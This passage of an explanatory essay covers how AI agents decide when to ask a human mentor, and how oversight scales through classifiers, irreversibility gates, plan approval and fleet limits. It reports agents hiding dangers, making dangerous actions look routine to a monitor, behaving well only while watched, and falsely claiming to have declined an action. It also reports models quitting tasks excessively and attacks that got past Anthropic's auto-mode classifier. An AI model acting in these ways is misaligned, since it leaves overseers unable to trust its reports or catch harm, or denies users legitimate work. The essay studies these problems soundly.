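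Training can help agents ask better questions. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers it found. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. A model trained on only one kind of task also improved on the other, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of things to ask about.

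### Telling agents to ask more

The follow-up *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested complete coding products, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. They rarely asked questions with their standard settings. *HiL-Dynamics* then gave them an extra tool for asking and strong instructions to use it, such as a warning that they would fail the task if they did not ask. Codex's average number of questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and its success rate over three attempts rose from 7% to 53%.

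The same instructions raised Claude Code's average by only 0.9 questions and its success rate to 12%. Claude Code tended to infer the answers from existing code instead of asking. A rule against this helped Claude Code but made little difference to Codex, which was already asking about as much as it could. With the best settings, Claude Code's success rate reached 15%, up from 3%. Even with the best instructions, all the products did much worse than with complete information, and their main weakness was still recall.

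These results show that low query rates partly reflect how developers have set up their agents. The results also come from models that have since been replaced. But Codex asked more than nine times as many questions to achieve its improvement. A mentor who can give 480 answers a day could serve 960 attempts at the old rate and 102 at the new one.

### Spending a fixed budget

The agents in these experiments can ask any number of questions. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to ration its requests for help. A small language model did household tasks in a text simulation, such as finding an object that someone might have moved. At any step it could call in a stronger AI model for help.

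The agent succeeded on 30% of the harder tasks without help, and on 67.5% with help at every step, an average of 7.8 times per task. With a trained policy for choosing when to ask, it succeeded on 62.5% while asking an average of once per task. When it asked at random about as often, it succeeded on 47.5%. When it asked whenever success looked unlikely, it succeeded on 42.5%, which is worse than asking at random.

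The obvious rule did badly because the agent kept falling back into trouble. The stronger model would get it out of a difficult situation and return control, and a few steps later the agent would be stuck again and ask once more. The trained policy takes these later requests into account. In simplified form, it asks if:

extra chance of success > r × extra number of requests expected

Here r is the penalty for each request. If r is 0.2, a request that raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points is worthwhile if it is the only one needed, but not if it leads to a second, because the total penalty is then 0.4. The researchers recorded what happened with and without help in training tasks, calculated the best policy for different penalties, and chose penalties that kept the number of requests within the budget.

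The lead over random asking was only six tasks out of 40, and some of that may be luck. The budget is also an average, not a strict limit. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent should ask where an answer will help most, which is not always where the agent is most likely to fail.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, start from the same idea and add a guarantee. They want an agent to ask as rarely as possible while limiting the share of cases in which it acts alone although help would have improved the result. That share is 100% minus recall, if recall refers to cases where help matters. They prove that the best rule is to ask whenever the probability that help would matter exceeds a threshold. Since nobody knows this probability exactly, their algorithm works with an estimate:

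1. The agent drafts an answer, and the algorithm scores how likely help is to improve it.
2. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent asks. If not, it still asks with a small probability μ.
3. If it asked, the algorithm checks whether help made a difference. If help mattered although the score was below the threshold, it lowers the threshold. If help mattered and the score was above the threshold, it raises the threshold slightly.

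As in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, only the random questions can reveal cases that the score misses. If the target for missed cases is α, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual share is at most:

α + √(8 ln(4/δ) / (μN)) + smaller terms

N is the number of cases so far in which help would have mattered. The guarantee holds regardless of which cases arise or how good the score is, though a poor score makes the agent ask more often.

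In tests on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, the researchers set α to the share of cases that each model missed when it decided for itself. They then compared the model's own choices with two types of score that improved with feedback. One type led to fewer requests in all 12 combinations of task and model, and the other did so in 11. Using the model's stated confidence alone was unreliable and sometimes led to many more requests.

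But for rare dangers, the guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. Suppose the agents in the worked case ask about a random 0.1% of their actions, which uses nearly half the budget. N has to reach about 3.5 million before the square-root term falls to 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, that would take the fleet of 100 agents 480 years.

The guarantee also limits only the share of dangerous actions that the agents miss, so the number missed can keep growing as they act more. If the agents miss 10% of dangerous actions, they miss 10 in the first million actions and 100 in the first ten million, by which time the chance of a catastrophe is back to 63%. Low average regret fails to prevent catastrophe for the same reason.

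### Cheap mistakes and rare dangers

In all these tests, mistakes do no lasting harm, and the agent or its designers can try again. A CoinRun level restarts. In HiL-Bench, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, so an agent could ruin the database in its first attempt and still pass. Min and colleagues ran their agent through 1,000 training tasks several times, with different amounts of help, to find out where help was useful. Agents and their designers can't use trial and error to learn when it is safe to delete the only copy of a patient's records, because a wrong deletion can't be undone.

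The tests also contain far more moments that call for a question than ordinary work probably does. Every task in HiL-Bench has at least three blockers, so an instruction to ask more will almost certainly help. The results don't show how many questions Codex would ask under the same instructions if nothing were missing. If dangers occur once in 10,000 actions, testers measuring recall would have to examine about a million actions to find 100 of them. They could plant dangers instead, as Anthropic did with its permission prompts, but that would test only for dangers they had thought of.

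The real problem may be easier in one respect, because a language model was trained on a great deal of text about deleted databases and wrong prescriptions, whereas the CoinRun agent was trained only on the game. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the blatantly dangerous commands in its experiment, close to the recall of the good signal in the worked case. The false-alarm rate could still be too high. Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4% of actions, and a signal that flagged that share would produce 40,000 queries per million actions, 17 times as many as the mentor can answer.

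### Agents that would choose not to ask

In the cases so far, the agent failed to ask because it didn't notice the danger or didn't act on its doubts. A misaligned agent might notice the danger and keep quiet. Plaut answers this objection by proposing to train agents that are unsure of their true objective.

The coffee-making robot shows why such an agent would ask. Suppose knocking the vase aside is worth 1 point if nobody cares about it and −9 if somebody does, reaching around it is worth 0.5, and asking subtracts 0.1. If the robot estimates an 80% chance that nobody cares, knocking the vase aside is worth −1 on average. Asking and following the answer is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so asking is the best choice. A robot whose own goal gives the vase no value expects 1 point from knocking it aside, whatever people want. Asking would lower its score by 0.1, or by 0.6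 if the mentor told it to reach around.

Plaut's reply therefore depends on whether training produces the right kind of uncertainty. The CoinRun agent had the wrong goal and no reason to hide anything, but it still rarely asked when it reached the coin. Its training had given it no reason to treat the coin and the wall as different goals. Uncertainty about the objective helps only if the true objective is one the agent considers possible.

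Designers could have a separate program decide when the agent must ask, as Kiyani and colleagues do. A misaligned agent could still get a dangerous action past that program by making it look routine. The agent could not avoid the random questions, but if these covered 0.1% of actions, humans would be asked about only one dangerous action in 1,000.

Testing may not reveal the problem either. Plaut notes that an agent might pretend to be aligned while people supervise it. He treats the move to unsupervised work as another unfamiliar situation where good behaviour may not carry over. An agent that reliably asked questions throughout training could stop once it concluded that nobody was checking.

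## Ways to need fewer questions, and what each gives up

If 100 agents share one mentor, they can ask about at most 0.24% of their actions. An owner can keep them within that limit by having them ask only about certain actions, having them ask about whole plans, handing routine decisions to software, having agents stop when they are unsure, or running fewer agents. Most deployments combine several of these.

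### Asking only about irreversible actions

In Anthropic's usage data, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day and asks only about those would ask 16 questions a day, so a mentor who can answer 480 a day could cover 30 agents. A fleet of 100 agents would need four mentors, and 10,000 would need 334. The rate doesn't fall as the agents learn, so the number of mentors needed grows in proportion to the fleet.

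The 0.8% comes from Claude's own judgment of each action, and a more cautious rule gives a much higher figure. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five classes, from those that only read data to those whose effects nobody can undo. Its gate asks a human before any action in the top three classes, which include effects that people can only partly reverse or compensate for. On recorded runs of harmless work, the gate would have asked 1,904 times in 8,761 actions, or 22%, a rate at which one mentor could barely keep up with one agent. A cruder rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer classification saved no questions. The 22% and the 0.8% aren't directly comparable, because the recorded runs came from two benchmarks, whereas nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering.

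People also disagree about what counts as reversible. With AI help, Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels, agreed with 75, and put 67 of the others in a more cautious class. Some of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen the change, or who could repair it. Whether an action is reversible can also change after the agent takes it. Restoring a file from a saved copy undoes the agent's edit, but it also erases anything a colleague has added since.

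An agent can make some of its actions reversible by saving a copy first. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated this for additions to private files, every file could be restored exactly, but only one of the 1,904 questions became unnecessary. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that vetoes, without asking anyone, any action it finds no acceptable way to undo. This takes none of the mentor's time, but it also blocks legitimate irreversible work, and somebody has to describe each new set of tools to the gate.

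Leaving the agent to judge when to stop doesn't look promising. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was fine to carry out, while the other contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. The models stopped correctly 58.5% of the time when the task involved changing something and 61.8% when it called only for a report. They were no more careful when a mistake would have had consequences.

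Recognizing every irreversible action would still miss harm that builds up from reversible ones. If an agent cuts a price by 1% a hundred times, the product ends up at 37% of its original price. The owner can restore the price but can't undo the sales made in the meantime. Anthropic judged each action in isolation, so the 0.8% figure leaves out this kind of harm.

Some dangerous combinations are easy to describe in advance. Reading a customer's file and fetching a web page each change nothing, but an agent that does both can leak the file by putting its contents in the web address. Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore treats web requests as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the owner has approved the destination. In 29 recorded runs of successful attacks on the agent, the gate would have triggered a question about the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times for the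 cruder rule. The protection added only nine questions to the harmless runs. But a rule like this works only for combinations that somebody has thought of.

### Asking about plans instead of steps

In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent sets out everything it intends to do, and the user can edit the plan before approving it. The user can still step in later. Anthropic says this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users tend to want it most.

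The time this saves depends on how many actions each plan covers. The table uses an assumed five minutes of a mentor's time per plan.

| Actions per plan | Plans per agent per day | Agents one mentor can cover | Review time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 15 seconds |
| 200 | 10 | 9 | 1.5 seconds |
| 2,000 | 1 | 96 | 0.15 seconds |

To supervise about 100 agents this way, a mentor would have to approve a full day's work at a time. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them, and five minutes may be enough to judge whether the goal and general approach are right. But five minutes is not enough to find one dangerous step among 2,000, and a plan for that much work probably wouldn't list every step anyway.

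The mentor also has to approve the plan before the agent has discovered what the work involves. In 37% of the pairs in *AgentAbstain*, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started using its tools. One example is a request to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Both steps look reasonable in a plan, but if no suitable seat is available, an agent that cancels first leaves the traveller with no flight. A mentor who foresaw the problem could have told the agent to check for a seat first. An agent that asks whenever the plan stops fitting the facts avoids the problem without that foresight, but it has to ask more questions.

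Batching saves time without making each decision coarser. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering leader who coached agents to collect their questions, send them together and repeat the key context. Suppose a mentor needs 40 seconds to recall what an agent is doing and 20 seconds to decide. Five separate questions take five minutes, while a batch of five about the same piece of work takes two minutes and 20 seconds. The mentor could then answer about 1,030 questions in an eight-hour day instead of 480. Until the batch is answered, the agent has to put the doubtful work aside or guess. Some teams at Anthropic also have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages reach people, and it may hold back one that a person needed to see.

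### Letting an automated check decide

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Previously, users had to approve commands and file changes themselves unless they had changed the settings. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

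1. Actions that only read data, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check. Users can review the edits afterwards.
2. Most other actions go to an AI classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
3. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage reconsiders what the filter flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.
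4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, the session ends.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 2,000 harmless actions a day gets about eight mistaken blocks. A mentor who had to settle each one could cover 60 agents. In practice, far fewer blocks reach a person because the agent usually finds another route. If mistaken blocks are independent, fewer than one in 1,000 sessions of 2,000 harmless actions will reach 20 of them, but about half of sessions of 5,000 will. The 20-block rule may therefore need adjusting as sessions get longer.

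The classifier saves almost all of the mentor's time, but it makes more errors as the fleet grows. Suppose again that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it goes ahead. For the table, suppose also that the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, as it did in Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of overstepping, and that nobody else checks them.

| Agents | Dangerous actions per day | Missed per day | Average time between catastrophes |
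|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 3.4 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 200 | 34 | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 340 | 7 hours |

For 10,000 agents to be as safe as 100, the miss rate would have to fall from 17% to 0.17%. The danger rates are invented, but the miss rate would have to fall a hundredfold whatever they were.

The fallback rule offers only limited protection. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that made up to three attempts in a row would get one past it 43% of the time before the rule took effect.

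A second classifier would reduce the miss rate to about 3% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but not at all if both made the same mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the mistakes can be shared. Classifiers do improve, though. After the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking auto mode, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on these deliberately difficult attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

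In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The agent could settle this by asking the user, but the automated check removes that question.

### Stopping when unsure

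An agent that is unsure can also give up. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models and 144 tasks where the user's instructions left out something important. Another language model simulated the tools, which included bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. A model also scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

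In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard instructions, the agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money. When told only that it could quit, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. When told that it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information, it stopped and asked which address to use.

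Across all the models, the strict instruction raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Simply mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Tasks it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
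| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Claude 4 Sonnet could quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness because its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. The tasks were designed to go wrong, so there was little useful work to lose. The same caution would reduce helpfulness more on ordinary tasks. Plaut, a co-author, notes that the experiment also doesn't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of just telling a model to be careful.

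Quitting also saves less human time than it seems to. The agent that stopped over the two Bitcoin addresses ended with a question, and somebody has to answer it or finish the job. If 100 agents each attempt ten tasks a day and quit 72% of them, 720 tasks come back. At one minute each, that is 12 hours of work a day, more than a mentor can handle. At GPT-5's quit rate, about 120 tasks would come back.

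Getting the amount of caution right is hard. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent in a maze could head for a goal or take a fixed reward for falling back to safety. With a reward of 0.1, the agent stopped falling back and made many errors. With 0.3 or more, it soon fell back every time. Only a narrow range around 0.2, close to the agent's initial success rate, produced useful behaviour, and even there the agent's performance stopped improving.

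The models in *AgentAbstain* also often stopped in the wrong places. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. A model that always acted or always refused would score zero. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it carried on and then claimed to have declined. Most of those runs involved actions that changed something, so anyone who relied on the agent's report would not know there was damage to repair.

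### Learning with nobody to ask

An agent that always stops in unfamiliar situations never learns which of them it could have handled. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Plaut study whether it can find out without a mentor. At each step, the agent either follows a policy it learned in training or does nothing, which earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well in one completely familiar situation, and its reward can fall only gradually as situations become less like that one.

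Some caution is essential. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts on its first step, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln T for a run of T steps, and divide it into small cells.
2. Outside the region, do nothing.
3. Inside it, act in each cell until the results show that acting there loses on average, then do nothing in that cell from then on.

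For a million steps, the radius is 13.8, and the cells are 0.01 wide if one measurement describes each situation. The agent's regret, measured here against the best choice at every step, then grows more slowly than the number of steps, as long as the situations all come from the same distribution.

This takes no human attention, but the guarantee is weak for runs of realistic length. With one measurement and every constant set to 1, the main term of the bound for a million steps is 1.9 million, while an agent that never did anything would lose at most 1 million. The bound drops below the most an inactive agent could lose only after about 25 million steps with one measurement, or about 10^390 steps with ten.

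The agent also still learns by making mistakes, though only ones that Liaw and Plaut describe as bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that in their model, no single loss is catastrophic if the run is long enough to make up for it. A longer run can't make up for wiping the only copy of a patient's records, so the guarantee doesn't cover the dangers for which a mentor matters most.

### Limiting the fleet

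The remaining option is to run no more agents than people can supervise, as Plaut recommends for high-stakes fields. Without some supervision, an agent can't learn what people want when it meets something as ambiguous as the vase on the counter. It should not have to guess unsupervised if a wrong guess could be irreparable.

Applying the principle requires a numerical limit. Plaut asks for at least partial supervision, but one mentor for 10,000 agents would meet that standard while supervising only 0.0024% of their actions. If a person must approve every irreversible action, and 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the limit is 30 agents per mentor, or 21 if the mentor should be busy no more than 70% of the time. A limit on actions would be harder to evade than a limit on agents, which an owner could get around by running the same 30 agents twice as fast. Some of Anthropic's teams limit how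 much work their agents do each day so that people can keep up with the reviews.

Plaut concedes that commercial pressure works against such a limit, and Catalini and colleagues explain why. Automating a task keeps getting cheaper as computing does, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. A company that skips verification keeps the gains and leaves much of the risk to others.

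Suppose a company earns $100 a day from each agent and can run either 30 supervised agents or 1,000 largely unsupervised ones. The larger fleet earns an extra $97,000 a day. If it also adds a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100,000 a day, so society is worse off. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 million, it expects to pay only $5,000 a day. It therefore gains $92,000 a day by running the larger fleet, and a competitor that keeps to 30 supervised agents may not survive.

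This explains why companies will resist a limit, but it doesn't show that a limit would be wrong. If the company had to insure against the full damage, the larger fleet would no longer be profitable. Catalini and colleagues prefer such liability rules, along with investment in verification, to holding back deployment. The economic argument against a fixed limit is that it treats all work alike. If expected harm were $1,000 a day instead of $100,000, a limit of 30 agents would lose $96,000 a day in benefits. Plaut's restriction of the limit to high-stakes fields answers much of this objection, but somebody has to decide which fields those are, and a fleet of general-purpose agents may work in several at once.

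Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be in a position to intervene when it matters. This is a good argument against mandatory approval, but a weaker one against limiting fleet size, because people can intervene only in work they have time to follow.

### Can fewer, better questions be enough?

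Plaut, Anthropic and Rakuten's Yusuke Kaji all think people can still use their judgment if agents ask them fewer and better-chosen questions. Kaji says he had to break work into small pieces with earlier models, because one wrong assumption at the start could waste a run of five hours or more. Anthropic reports that he can now hand over a whole task and spend his time on the decisions that only people should make.

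The best argument for this view is that most actions need no human judgment. One engineering team at Anthropic first reviewed every decision its agents made on a large backlog of work and marked those that needed a person. It then taught the agents to raise such decisions themselves. If these decisions increase more slowly than the work, and old answers apply to new cases, a few people could guide a very large number of agents.

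Better tools can make some questions unnecessary. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examines agents that must find the right record before making a change they can't undo. When a search returned only the first of several matching records, even the newest models acted as if it were the only match. Asking the user helped only if the answer could tell the records apart. For example, when two customers share a name, asking for the street can identify the right one, but asking "Shall I go ahead?" is useless. In a retail test where the search automatically checked the customer's street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched.

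Catalini and colleagues call the arrangement dynamically unstable and doubt that it can last. Early AI products succeeded where people could check the result in seconds, such as a picture or a few lines of code. But an expert may need days to check work that took an agent days to produce. The supply of experts may also shrink, because people become experts partly by doing the routine work that agents now take over. If a tenth of the mentors retired each year and nobody replaced them, the attention budget would halve in under seven years, even if the fleet stayed the same size.

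A stronger reason for doubt is that the agents choose the questions. A person who sees only what the agents bring up can't tell whether the list is short because little needed attention or because the agents missed something. Kaji would probably find out in time, since a bad business decision tends to show up in the results and his team can correct it. If an error is irreparable, the damage may be the first sign that an agent should have asked. To catch these omissions earlier, people would have to check a sample of the actions the agents didn't ask about, which takes up the same limited attention they need for answering questions.
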